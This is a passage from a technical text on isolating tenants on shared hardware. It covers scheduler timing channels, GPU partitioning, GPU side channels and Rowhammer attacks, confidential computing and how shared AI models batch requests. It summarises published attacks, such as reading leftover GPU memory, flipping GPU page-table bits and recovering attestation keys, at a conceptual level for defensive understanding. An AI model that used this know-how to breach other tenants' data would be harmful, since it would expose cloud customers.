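In 2016 Kaveh Razavi and colleagues went further and altered a neighbour's data. Repeatedly reading one row of some memory chips can flip bits in the row beside it. The monitor does not detect the flip as a write, so it makes no private copy of the page, and the change appears in every guest that shares it. The researchers used such flips to corrupt a key that controlled logins to a neighbouring guest, and then logged in.

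VMware stopped merging pages between virtual machines by default in late 2014. Administrators can still let chosen machines share pages by giving them the same salt, a value the monitor uses when looking for matches. Pages within one machine still merge, but this saves almost no memory in the example of the 30 guests, because the duplicates are in different guests.

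## Schedulers that limit what timing reveals

A timing leak requires that one tenant's work affect the timing of events for another tenant, and that the second tenant be able to measure the effect. A scheduler determines who runs and for how long, so it can interfere with either condition and control the use of time much as a supervisor controls the use of memory. Early designers did not use schedulers this way, because they wanted quick replies.

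### The CTSS queue

CTSS had to answer small requests quickly without starving long calculations. Saltzer's *CTSS Technical Notes* describes a scheduler that kept waiting programs in a set of queues, typically nine, with levels numbered from 0 and served in that order. A program at level *j* could run for 2*ʲ* quanta, a quantum being the shortest turn the scheduler gave. A program that needed more time moved to level *j* + 1, where it waited behind every program at the lower levels but got a turn twice as long. A program that had waited about 60 seconds without running moved back one level, toward 0.

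The longer turns reduced the time spent moving programs in and out of memory. A calculation that needed 100 quanta and started at level 0 got 63 of them in its first six turns (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) and finished during the seventh, instead of taking 100 turns of one quantum each. Large programs took longer to load, so they started at a higher-numbered level, where each turn was long enough to justify the loading time.

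About every 200 milliseconds, the scheduler checked whether a program with higher priority had arrived. When a program stopped to wait for typing, the scheduler ignored its past running time and later returned it to its starting level. This helped people working at terminals, but a user could probably have kept a long calculation near the front of the queue by having it occasionally ask for input.

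The batch job ran whenever nobody at a terminal needed the processor. A scheduler like this, which never leaves the machine idle while work is waiting, is called work-conserving.

### What spare time reveals

Suppose tenants X and Y take turns of up to 10 milliseconds, and X always has work to do. Y needs its full 10 milliseconds in its first and third turns, but only 2 in its second and fourth. The table compares a work-conserving scheduler with one that gives each tenant a fixed slot:

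| Y's turn | Time Y uses | X's next start, work-conserving | X's next start, fixed slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| 2 | 2 ms | 32 ms | 40 ms |
| 3 | 10 ms | 52 ms | 60 ms |
| 4 | 2 ms | 64 ms | 80 ms |

Under the work-conserving scheduler, the intervals between X's starts are 20, 12, 20 and 12 milliseconds. X subtracts its own 10 milliseconds from each and gets 10, 2, 10 and 2, the times that Y used. This works even if Y isn't cooperating with X.

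With fixed slots, X starts every 20 milliseconds whatever Y does, so X learns nothing about Y from its own starting times. But the processor sits idle whenever a tenant doesn't fill its slot. A tenant that uses 20 per cent of its 10-millisecond slot leaves the processor idle for the other 8 milliseconds. If X fills its slots and Y always uses 20 per cent of its own, the processor is idle 40 per cent of the time, rising to 80 per cent if both use only 20 per cent.

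Fixed slots also slow down anyone with a burst of work, because they cannot use the time that others leave unused. The average CTSS request needed 0.88 seconds of processor time. If CTSS had reserved an equal slot for each of 30 users, that request would have taken about 26 seconds, even if the other 29 users were idle.

Some systems cannot use fixed slots because they must meet deadlines. Rate-monotonic scheduling, common in control systems, gives higher priority to tasks that repeat more often, so a frequent task with work to do interrupts a rarer one. Son and Alves-Foss proved that in some configurations these timing requirements make it impossible to close the covert channel completely.

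### Lattice scheduling

Digital's engineers faced the same choice for the VAX security kernel. In their patent *Lattice scheduler method for reducing the impact of covert-channel countermeasures*, Hu and Mason observed that not all leaks matter on a military system. A program cleared for Secret data may read unclassified files, so letting it learn how busy the unclassified programs are does no harm.

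Each program has a secrecy class, made up of a level, such as Secret, and a set of categories, such as NATO or NUCLEAR. One class dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's categories. Top Secret NUCLEAR dominates Secret NUCLEAR but not Secret NATO.

The scheduler gives each class with waiting programs a time slot. If those programs finish early, it gives the rest of the slot to a class that dominates theirs, then to one that dominates that class, and so on. When it runs out of such classes, it can run trusted system work or leave the processor idle. It can also clear the cache, apply any other countermeasures and try a different sequence of classes.

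The scheduler passes on unused time only in the direction in which information may flow, from lower classification levels to higher ones. If unclassified programs use 2 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond slot, Secret programs can have the other 8. But if Top Secret programs leave 8 milliseconds unused, programs at lower levels get none of it.

This also reduces how often the system has to clear the cache, which a secure system might otherwise do at every switch. With three classes that fill their slots in the order unclassified, Secret, Top Secret, the scheduler clears the cache only when it returns from Top Secret to unclassified, which is once per round instead of three times.

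The method suits an army better than a public cloud. Cloud customers have no right to read each other's data, so no class dominates any other and all the spare time goes to waste, as with fixed slots.

### Fuzzy time

Neither lattice scheduling nor fixed slots can separate programs that run at the same moment on different processors. Some VAX computers had several processors that reached memory through one shared bus. A Secret program could send a 1 by flooding the bus for a millisecond with requests, or a 0 by leaving it alone, while an unclassified program on another processor measured how quickly its own requests went through. In *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, Gray puts the rate of this channel at more than 1,000 bits a second.

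Digital wanted to keep its standard hardware, so it made time harder for programs to measure. Hu (1992) defined fuzzy time as a collection of techniques that add noise to every clock a program can use. The kernel held back any event that could serve as a clock, including timer interrupts and the completion of disk requests, and delivered it at random ticks averaging 20 milliseconds apart. It rounded the time of day to the nearest tenth of a second. Each processor had its own random ticks, so the sender could not tell when the receiver would next get a reading.

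In Digital's tests, the bus channel fell below 10 bits a second. But Gray pointed out that the tests showed only how fast Digital's own programs could communicate, and better-designed programs might be faster. Gray's attempts to calculate the channel's capacity failed because even a tenth of a second involved 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of signals. In *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, Trostle (1993) predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits a second, or about one bit per tick, in a model with the same average interval. Trostle suggested redesigning the scheduler to close or reduce the channel.

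Fuzzy time used 5 to 6 per cent of the processor's capacity on Digital's benchmarks, which measured total work done. Digital did not report the effect on response times. Each disk request waited for a tick before it went out, and the reply waited for another, which might have added about 20 milliseconds per request. A database that made 100 requests in sequence would then have taken two seconds longer. Karger and colleagues gave administrators a privilege to turn the kernel's covert-channel defences on or off, so a site that did not need them could avoid the slowdown.

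Gray proposed a scheme whose leakage is easier to calculate. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit determines whether the processors compete for the bus as usual or take fixed turns. The programs can keep accurate 10-millisecond clocks, because during fixed turns there is nothing to measure. Gray assumed that a receiver could distinguish 100 levels of bus traffic. The table applies Gray's model to four processors, three of which make no ordinary use of the bus:

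| Share of time with open competition | Capacity of the leak | Share of the bus available to the busy processor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 664 bits a second | 100 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 331 bits a second | 62.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 66 bits a second | 32.5 per cent |
| 1.5 per cent | 10 bits a second | 26 per cent |
| 0 | 0 | 25 per cent |

Reducing the leak to 10 bits a second adds almost as much overhead as closing it. The scheme also needs special bus hardware and covers only the bus, whereas fuzzy time weakens every timing channel that depends on the affected clocks.

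Fuzzy time is harder to apply on modern processors because programs can often read a precise clock directly. An x86 processor, for example, has a counter that advances billions of times a second, and programs can normally read it. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) examined whether a cloud's virtual machine monitor could take such timers away from its guests. After Spectre was disclosed in 2018, the makers of the main web browsers reduced the precision of the clocks that web pages can read. But a page can build a clock from other features, for example by giving a video subtitles that change every millisecond and checking which one is showing.

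### Predictive mitigation

An observer across the network has an accurate clock that the operator cannot make less precise, so the operator can control only when results leave the machine. The simplest defence is to hold every result until the longest possible running time has passed, but that may be hundreds of times the typical running time. *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels* cites a database system, Fuzz, that limits the delay by cutting off queries that run too long. Its overhead was still 2.5 to 6 times, and some answers lost accuracy.

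In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (2010), Askarov, Zhang and Myers proposed a mitigator that releases outputs on a predicted schedule. It holds an output that is ready early until its scheduled time, and switches to a slower schedule when an output is late. An observer learns something new from the timing only when a prediction is wrong.

In a simple version, the schedule starts with one output per unit of time, and the interval doubles after each misprediction. *N* mispredictions take at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2*ᴺ*⁻¹ = 2*ᴺ* − 1 units. After *T* units, therefore, *N* can be at most log₂(*T* + 1). Each misprediction happened at one of *T* moments or not at all, so its timing reveals at most log₂(*T* + 1) bits. Multiplying the two gives

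leakage ≤ (log₂(*T* + 1))² bits

With a unit of one millisecond, the bound is about 474 bits for the first hour and 695 for the first day. A channel that carried one bit every millisecond would leak 3.6 million bits in an hour. The bound holds whether the delays come from the cache, the scheduler or the program itself, but it does not rule out a 512-bit key leaking within a day.

The drawback is delay. If the interval starts at 10 milliseconds and one output takes a second, the interval doubles six times to 640 milliseconds, and in this simple version every later output must follow that slower schedule. Askarov and colleagues showed that a mitigator can meet any chosen limit on leakage, but tighter limits reduce performance.

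A small total leak can still reveal some tenants' secrets. Wei and colleagues tested how well an attacker could use loading time to tell which of 200 websites someone was opening in Chrome. With predictive mitigation, the attacker's three best guesses included the right site 10.7 per cent of the time on average. For almost 9 per cent of the sites, however, they included it more than 90 per cent of the time.

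Sites were at risk if their loading time fell near a point where the schedule doubles. If the release times are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, a page that loads in about 3 seconds always appears at 4, along with many others. A page that takes between 3.9 and 4.1 seconds appears sometimes at 4 and sometimes at 8, and few other pages share that pattern. The defence made some sites easier to recognise than they were without it, and users could not easily predict which ones.

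Random delays also protected some programs better than others. One setting reduced the attacker's average success on a graph-analysis program from 56.5 to 17 per cent but left it at 41.5 per cent for the browser. A guarantee about average leakage therefore gives an individual tenant only weak protection.

### Deterministic execution and StopWatch

A more radical defence against neighbours is to give the tenant's machine no access to real time. Under deterministic execution, a program's results depend only on its explicit inputs. When the program reads the clock, the system returns a value calculated from the number of instructions the program has executed. If a neighbour slows the program down, the program's clock slows too.

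A program that can run two threads at once can measure time even when the system hides the clock, because one thread can count in a loop while the other reads the count. The operating system therefore also has to make the interaction between threads repeatable. Determinator, which Amittai Aviram, Bryan Ford and colleagues presented in 2010, did this by letting threads exchange data only at defined points. Programs whose threads rarely interacted ran about as fast as on a conventional system, but frequent interaction slowed programs down.

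The scheduler can remain work-conserving, since no program can tell when it received extra time. But the results eventually reach someone with a real clock. Deterland, which Weiyi Wu and Bryan Ford described in 2015, therefore combined deterministic time inside a virtual machine with mitigators that pace its outside communication. It ran existing Linux systems, with a performance overhead that depended on the workload and the permitted leakage.

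StopWatch, by Peng Li, Debin Gao and Michael Reiter (2013), runs three copies of each virtual machine on different servers, placed so that any two customers' virtual machines share at most one server. All three copies receive each network packet at the median of the times the three servers propose. Disk results arrive a fixed delay after the request, measured on a virtual clock that advances as the copy executes instructions. StopWatch sends each reply once two of the three copies have produced it, which is also the median time.

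Suppose the proposed times for a packet are 10, 12 and 14 milliseconds, so it arrives at the median, 12. If a busy neighbour delays the third server until 40, the median is still 12. If the neighbour instead delays the first server until 40, the median moves to 14. A neighbour on one server can therefore move the median only between the times proposed by the other two. StopWatch does not remove the signal entirely. An attacker who controls several virtual machines may also influence more than one copy, so the designers considered using more copies to counter this.

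StopWatch requires a provider to run three copies of every virtual machine, so the provider's servers can hold only a third as many customers. In the designers' tests, file downloads and computing benchmarks took up to nearly three times as long with StopWatch.

### Time protection

Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser argued in 2019 that operating systems should protect time as they protect memory. Their version of the seL4 microkernel leaves the clock visible but is designed to remove every way one tenant could affect another's speed. It divides the hardware that can be divided and resets the rest whenever it switches tenants.

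Emptying the largest caches at every switch would take too long, so the kernel divides them among the tenants. Part of a memory page's address determines where in the cache its data can go. The kernel gives each tenant only pages that map to that tenant's part of the cache, a technique called cache colouring. It also gives each tenant a separate copy of most kernel code, because a shared copy would let one tenant detect which kernel routines another had used.

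The smallest caches and the record of past branches cannot be divided this way, so the kernel clears them between tenants. Clearing a cache takes longer if the last tenant changed a lot of data, because the processor must first write that data back to memory. The delay would reveal how much the last tenant changed, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next tenant.

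If a switch takes 50 microseconds and a slot lasts 10 milliseconds, switching takes about 0.5 per cent of the processor's time. Two tenants with equal shares also each get only half of the large cache. In tests on Intel and Arm processors, the slowdown was usually a few per cent or less, excluding the idle time from fixed slots.

The guarantee depends on hardware that the kernel can fully reset. Nils Wistoff and colleagues found in 2021 that software could not adequately reset even a simple RISC-V processor. Adding one instruction to clear the processor's internal state closed all five channels they tested. Time protection also does not close the bus channel that worried Digital. Ordinary processors cannot divide the memory bus between tenants running at the same time, so the kernel would have to give all the cores to one tenant at a time.

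### What operators use, and what they give up

Fixed slots are in commercial use on aircraft, where operating systems built to the ARINC 653 standard run each group of programs in its own part of a repeating schedule. The main purpose is safety, because a faulty program cannot take time from one the pilots depend on. Browser makers use a form of fuzzy time. Digital cancelled the VAX kernel, which used lattice scheduling, before it reached the market. Predictive mitigation, deterministic execution and StopWatch remain mainly in research. Companies use seL4 in products, but time protection is still largely experimental.

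Cloud providers usually divide processors between customers by core instead of by time. Amazon, for example, gives most types of virtual machine their own cores while they run, but not its cheaper "burstable" types. A core may stand idle when its tenant is not using it, but the tenant has already paid for it. Tenants on neighbouring cores can still compete for memory bandwidth, and often for a shared cache.

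None of these defences combines low leakage, full utilisation and low delay. If Y leaves 8 milliseconds of its slot unused, the scheduler can let X run early, which X may notice, or leave the processor idle. It can also let X run but hold X's results until they would have been ready anyway, so X gains nothing. Alternatively, the provider can fill the gap with its own work, as CTSS did with its batch job. This keeps the machine busy, and it doesn't reveal Y's activity if the extra work stops on time and leaves no trace in the caches, but X's results arrive no sooner. Sun and Xiao proved a similar limit for prompt caches, where the saved time comes from work that another tenant has already done.

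## Dividing AI accelerators between tenants

A company that runs its own AI model in the cloud may not need a whole accelerator, so operators divide accelerators between tenants. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA's H100, for example, has 132 compute units that share a large cache and 80 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA offers three main ways to share a GPU: tenants can take turns on the whole chip, use it at the same time, or each have a fixed part of it.

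### Turns, shared execution and partitions

Under time slicing, the default, the GPU switches between programs, running one at a time. Each program has its own address space, but NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that this method provides no memory or fault isolation between tenants' shares. Nothing reserves memory for a tenant, so one tenant could presumably use all of it. The GPU also divides time equally among processes rather than tenants, so a tenant that runs four processes beside a neighbour's one gets four fifths of the GPU's time.

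The Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs on a GPU at once, which helps when none of them is large enough to keep the GPU busy. The programs have separate address spaces but share the cache, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware. An operator can cap the share of compute units that a program uses, though NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* explains that the cap doesn't reserve any units for that program. By default, MPS serves one user at a time. An option lets it serve several users at once but removes the isolation between them.

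Faults spread easily under MPS because all the programs run inside one shared context, the GPU's equivalent of a process. In an example from NVIDIA, program A runs on GPU 0, B on GPUs 0 and 1, C on GPU 1, and D on GPU 2. If A causes a fatal error, A, B and C all have to exit, and only D keeps running. C has to exit even though it shares no GPU with A, because both share one with B.

*Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) sorts these faults into 19 scenarios. Fourteen involve bad memory accesses, the most common type in practice. NVIDIA handles these in open-source driver code, which the researchers changed to redirect the bad access to a dummy page, so the hardware can continue, and then end only the faulty program. Closed firmware handles the other five, which arise in the compute units. For these, the researchers kept a standby program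 that could take over the model already in GPU memory, and it restored normal speed in 355 milliseconds.

NVIDIA offers a partial remedy, a mode described in *Common Tasks* that gives each MPS partition exclusive compute units. From driver release 610, this mode confines many compute-unit faults to the program that caused them. Other tenants cannot use a partition's idle units, so the scheduler is no longer work-conserving.

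Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU into as many as seven instances. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the feature, each instance has its own path through the memory system, including its own part of the cache, and one customer cannot affect another's work or scheduling.

| | Time slicing | MPS | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute units | All of them, in turn | Shared, with optional caps or partitions | Separate |
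| Memory capacity | Shared | Shared, with optional caps | Separate |
| Cache and memory bandwidth | Shared, in turn | Shared | Separate |
| Effect of a program's fatal fault | No isolation promised | Usually ends every program on the GPU | Stays within the instance |
| Most programs or instances | No fixed limit | 60 | 7 |

MIG's drawback is that instances come in only a few sizes. NVIDIA's *Concepts* gives the example of a 40-gigabyte A100, which divides into eight 5-gigabyte memory slices. If each tenant's model needs 6 gigabytes, each tenant must take two slices. Four tenants then fill the GPU while using only 24 of its 40 gigabytes, although the undivided memory could hold six such models. Operators also cannot resize instances until the running work has finished.

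### Data left in local memory

Separate address spaces do not protect data that a program leaves where the next program can read it. In January 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed such a flaw, LeftoverLocals, in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Each compute unit has a small, fast local memory that programs use as scratch space. These GPUs did not clear it between programs, so another user's program could read what was left there.

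On one AMD card, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time a program ran on the GPU. A single question to a model with 7 billion weights involved many such runs and leaked about 181 megabytes, enough for a listener on the same machine to reconstruct the model's reply with high precision. The researchers did not find the flaw on NVIDIA's GPUs. The fix was to clear the memory before reuse, as Multics had done with its storage half a century earlier.

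### What neighbours can learn from timing

Time slicing on a GPU leaks timing information between tenants, much as a work-conserving scheduler does on an ordinary processor. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that NVIDIA's scheduler limits how long a slice can last but ends it early if the program has no more work. An observer can therefore run a task of known length that spans two slices. The extra time the task takes to finish is the length of the neighbour's slice in between.

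The researchers tried to identify which of 20 image-recognition models a neighbour was training. Across three generations of GPU, their average F1 score, which counts both false and missed identifications, was 94.4 per cent. When a varying number of other programs also ran on the GPU, the score fell to as low as 50.2 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent expected from guessing. About 92 per cent of the time, they could also tell which of 200 websites a neighbour was opening in Chrome, and turning on MPS made no real difference.

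MIG should prevent such leaks, since its tenants neither take turns nor share a cache. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Behind Bars* that one instance on an H100 could not push another's data out of the cache. But they found that a memory barrier in one instance, which makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin, delayed certain reads in the others. The average delay was under 1 per cent, but it was steady enough to detect.

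Programs seldom issue barriers directly, but on the H100 every task a program sends to the GPU causes one. A language model sends thousands of tasks for each reply, with timing that depends on the model's design. Gu and colleagues used three-second recordings to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of 94.3 per cent. They could also count the tokens in one small model's replies, and the count was exactly right 97.4 per cent of the time for replies of 30 to 100 tokens.

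This count works only if the model answers one request at a time. When it answers several in a batch, an observer may see that replies of certain lengths have ended without knowing which request each one answers. The researchers argue that small batches are normal on MIG instances, which suit lightly used models. The side channel did not work on the older A100, where sending a task does not cause a barrier. NVIDIA told them that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation, which weakens the signal.

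Researchers have found other shared parts that MIG does not divide. In 2024 *Veiled Pathways* described covert channels that use changes in the memory's clock frequency to pass data between instances. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, examined NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a GPU to an ordinary processor and lets the GPU use both memories. Hardware counters record how often the GPU reads each region of the processor's memory, and after 256 reads the driver moves the data to the GPU. The GPU has only 256 counters, which all MIG instances share. If a neighbour's work takes over a tenant's counter, the count restarts and the data moves later than the tenant expected.

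Tenants also share the driver, which responds more slowly when another tenant is busy. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to estimate how many tokens another tenant's language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. NVIDIA replied that it does not consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse.

Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes these channels but may leave others. Servers link their GPUs through fast connections such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and *NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) showed that traffic on one GPU's links could affect traffic on another's, even between virtual machines on Google's cloud.

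Shannon's formula makes the covert channels easier to compare. The capacities below allow for each channel's error rate, assuming that 1s and 0s go wrong equally often:

| What the tenants share | Where the test took place | Capacity, bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of memory barriers | Between MIG instances on an H100 | 1,570 |
| Driver | Between MIG instances on a GH200 | about 6,100 |
| Page counters | Between MIG instances on a GH200 | about 7,500 |
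| NVLink | Between two GPUs | about 51,000 |

Even the slowest of these channels could carry a 512-bit key in a third of a second, but only if a program on the sender's side cooperated. Without that cooperation, the channels have revealed which model a tenant is running and how long the model's inputs or replies are. None of these studies recovered the text of a prompt.

### Memory faults

Altering a neighbour's data is a more serious breach. The bit flips that Kaveh Razavi and colleagues used against virtual machines in 2016 also occur in GPU memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first paper to report them there. It found only eight, in four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. It used the flips to reduce a model's accuracy. *GPUBreach* (2026) used them against the GPU's page tables, which determine the memory each program can reach. An attacker who changes the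 right entry can read and write all the GPU's memory, including other tenants' data.

NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which repairs one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detects two. This was a reasonable defence while bit flips were rare. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then found a more intense pattern of memory accesses, which produced 14,311 flips per bank on the A6000, compared with two per bank for *GPUHammer*, and 23,597 on another GPU model. With so many flips, some fell in the same block. Across four types of GPU, *GPUThor* found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. Error correction may fail to notice three flips in the same block.

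With error correction on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour, which stopped every program and required a reset. If recovery takes 20 minutes, as it can in the cloud, the GPU would be out of service a quarter of the time. The GPU also kept running for about 10 milliseconds after it detected an error, which was long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data and take control of the system.

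All four GPUs are workstation models that clouds also rent out, and tenants share them by time slicing. The results show that an operator who shares the affected models between strangers cannot rely on error correction. The A100 uses another type of memory, so the results may not apply to the largest AI services.

### Keeping out the operator

None of these boundaries restrains the operator, who installs the driver and sets up the partitions. Confidential computing is an attempt to do so with hardware that the operator owns but cannot open. For a model on a GPU, it works roughly as follows:

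1. The server starts an encrypted virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read, so the operator's software can pause or stop the machine but sees only scrambled data.
2. The GPU switches to a protected mode. It refuses requests from the rest of the server to read its memory, and it exchanges data with the virtual machine only in encrypted form.
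3. The processor and the GPU each measure the software they have loaded, by computing a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes. They sign the measurements with keys that the manufacturer built into the chips. The signed report also includes a random number chosen by the client, so the operator can't reuse an old one.
4. The client checks the signatures and compares the measurements with those of software it has approved. This check is called attestation.
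5. Only then does the client release the key to its data, encrypted so that only the machine described in the report can use it. A company that wants to hide its model from the operator can release the key to the weights in the same way.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. An approved program that leaks prompts by writing them to an unencrypted log will still pass the check. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* recommends confidential machines for sensitive AI work but notes that they do not protect against flaws in the application or against authorised users with access to the machine.

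Encryption does not hide timing either. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing for single MIG instances on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but it had not released the driver needed for this when Gu and colleagues did their work, so they could not test whether the barrier channel still works when confidential computing is on.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to answer requests that are too demanding for the model on a customer's phone or computer. It uses servers with Apple's own chips instead of encrypted virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs, but the client checks them in a similar way. Apple records the measurement of every software release in a public log that it can add to but not secretly change. A customer's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested software appears in the log.

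Apple set five requirements for the service. It may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards. Technical means, and not just policy, must enforce this. Staff must have no privileged access that bypasses the protections, even to repair an outage, so the servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging. An attacker must not be able to single out one customer's requests without attacking the whole system. Finally, outside researchers must be able to verify the other guarantees, so Apple publishes the software images for them to inspect.

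The fourth requirement is unusual, because most attestation schemes protect the contents of a request without hiding who sent it. Apple's devices send requests through another company's relay, which hides the customer's network address. They prove their right to use the service with single-use credentials that do not identify the customer. A corrupt employee who took over one server would therefore have trouble steering a particular person's requests to it.

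### Overheads and physical attacks

In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested language models on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs and found that protected mode slowed most typical requests by less than 7 per cent. The GPU calculated at almost full speed, and most of the delay came from encrypting data sent between the processor and the GPU. Larger models and longer texts need more calculation for each transfer, so their slowdown was close to zero.

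Physical attacks are a bigger problem, because the operator has physical access to the hardware. In autumn 2025, several groups of researchers broke these protections with small circuit boards placed between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM used a board costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses on servers with older DDR4 memory, defeating protections from both Intel and AMD. TEE.fail recorded encrypted traffic to newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000.

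TEE.fail exploited the way server processors encrypt memory. To save time, the processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value every time, so an observer can recognise repetitions. TEE.fail used these repetitions to recover the secret keys with which an Intel processor signs its attestation reports. Anybody with such a key can sign a report for an unprotected machine, and the client will hand over its data. TEE.fail also used the keys to defeat attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs and run AI work outside the protected environment while appearing to be inside it. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks.

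An operator can also break in using only software, at least in the laboratory. In January 2026, researchers at the German institute CISPA disclosed StackWarp, a flaw that let a malicious host alter the execution of a program inside AMD's encrypted virtual machines. AMD could fix that flaw with an update, whereas better memory encryption requires new processors.

Confidential computing therefore protects well against curious administrators and intruders who take over the hypervisor, but much less well against an operator who is willing to open the server. Apple tries to address this risk by photographing each server's components before sealing the server, fitting a switch that detects tampering, and having an outside observer monitor the process. Customers still have to trust Apple and the observer to carry out these steps properly.

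### The cost of a private copy

Giving each tenant its own copy of the model on its own GPUs provides the strongest separation. As Red Hat points out, it also gives the lowest utilisation and the highest cost per tenant. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The weights alone need two H100s, so no MIG instance could hold the model.

Private copies for 100 customers would take 200 GPUs. If each customer kept a copy busy 3 per cent of the time, three copies on six GPUs could do the same work, with some extra capacity for busy periods. A bank or an army may decide that the other 194 GPUs are worth paying for. Most customers will not, so AI services usually serve many customers from the same copy. The operator can run that copy under confidential computing, but the customers then share one protected machine, and its encryption does not isolate them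 from one another.

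## The gateway and batch scheduler of a shared AI model

When customers share one copy of a model, the serving software has to keep them apart by matching every prompt, intermediate result and output token to the right request. No processor check or hypervisor separates them, because the inference engine is a single program and can access all of its own GPU memory, regardless of whose text it holds.

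### The path of a request

A customer's program sends the gateway a prompt and an API key, a secret string that the provider issued to the customer's account. The gateway sits between customers and the model, much as the Datanet-30 sat between users and the GE-235 at Dartmouth. It looks up the account, checks that the account is within its rate limit, and sends the request to an instance, which is one copy of the model running on its own group of GPUs.

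The choice of instance depends partly on what each instance has already computed. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, its key and its value, and uses them again for every later token. They do not change as the reply grows, so the engine stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, they normally take up about 330 kilobytes per token, or 3.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens.

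Two prompts that open with the same text have the same keys and values for that text, so an instance that has processed one can start the other partway through. Many gateways therefore use cache-aware routing. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) explains that such a gateway scores each instance by its load and by how much of the prompt's opening text it has stored. People who use the same application send the same opening instructions, so their prompts tend to go to the same instance. The time saved can reveal to one customer what another has sent.

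At the instance, the request joins a queue. The engine works in steps, running the model once per step on a batch of tokens. Sun and Xiao also compared the schedulers of the main engines and found that all admit waiting requests in order of arrival by default, up to a limit on tokens per step. In vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, the default limit ranges from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, depending on the GPU's memory.

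A request first goes through prefill, in which the model processes the prompt. The engine can handle many prompt tokens in one step because it has them all from the start. After that, the reply grows by one token per step. Suppose the limit is 2,048 tokens and three customers are already receiving replies. Prompt P, with 5,000 tokens, arrives just before prompt Q, with 600:

| Step | Tokens for replies in progress | Tokens of P | Tokens of Q | Total |
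|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2,045 | 0 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 3 | 2,045 | 0 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 3 | 910 | 600 | 1,513 |
| 4 | 5 | – | – | 5 |

P and Q both get their first output token at the end of step 3, then join the replies in progress. If Q had arrived first, it would have got its first token two steps earlier. When a reply ends, another request can take its place at the next step, without waiting for the whole batch to finish. This is called continuous batching, and it means the requests processed together can change at every step.

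The engine returns each output token with its request number, and the gateway sends the token over the connection that the customer's program has kept open. The gateway usually does not pass the customer's identity any further into the system. Addagada (2026) points out in *Governing the KV Cache* that the engine does not have the authenticated identity and indexes stored keys and values only by the text they were computed from.

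| Stage | What distinguishes one customer's request from another's |
|---|---|
| Authentication and rate limit | API key and account |
| Routing | Usually nothing: the rule compares load and opening text |
| Queue | Request number and time of arrival |
| Prefill and output | Request number, with a list of its places in the batch and in memory |
| Keys and values kept for reuse | Nothing, unless the operator adds a salt for each customer |
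| Return | Request number, which the gateway matches to an open connection |

### What keeps prompts apart in a batch

Inside the model, every token in the batch is a row of numbers. Most of the work is multiplying these rows by the weights. If *x* is one token's row and *W* is a table of weights, the result is *xW*, which doesn't depend on any other row. The engine never changes the weights.

Attention is the part of the model that combines information from different tokens. For token *t* of request *r*, it computes

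output(*r*, *t*) = *a*₁*v*(*r*, 1) + *a*₂*v*(*r*, 2) + … + *aₜv*(*r*, *t*)

Here *v*(*r*, *j*) is the stored value of the request's *j*th token. The numbers *a*₁ to *aₜ* add up to 1, and the model calculates them by comparing token *t* with the stored keys of the same request. Every term belongs to request *r*, so deleting the other requests from the batch would leave the result unchanged, which is noninterference, at least for exact arithmetic.

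The engine still has to find the right keys and values. vLLM stores them in blocks of 16 tokens, scattered through the GPU's memory, and keeps a list of each request's blocks. The list resembles the page table that an operating system keeps for each program. The processor stops a program from accessing memory outside its page table, but in vLLM the same program writes the list and reads the memory. If a bug put another customer's block on the list, attention would use that customer's text and the GPU would not stop it. The GCOS III supervisor was similarly unprotected, because it ran with its bounds checks suspended.

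### Experts with limited room

Many large models no longer process every token independently outside attention. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of each layer consist of many separate networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, according to *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026).

Tokens from the whole batch may want the same expert. To keep the work even, some designs limit how many tokens an expert accepts per batch:

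limit = *k* × *C* × (tokens in the batch) / *n*

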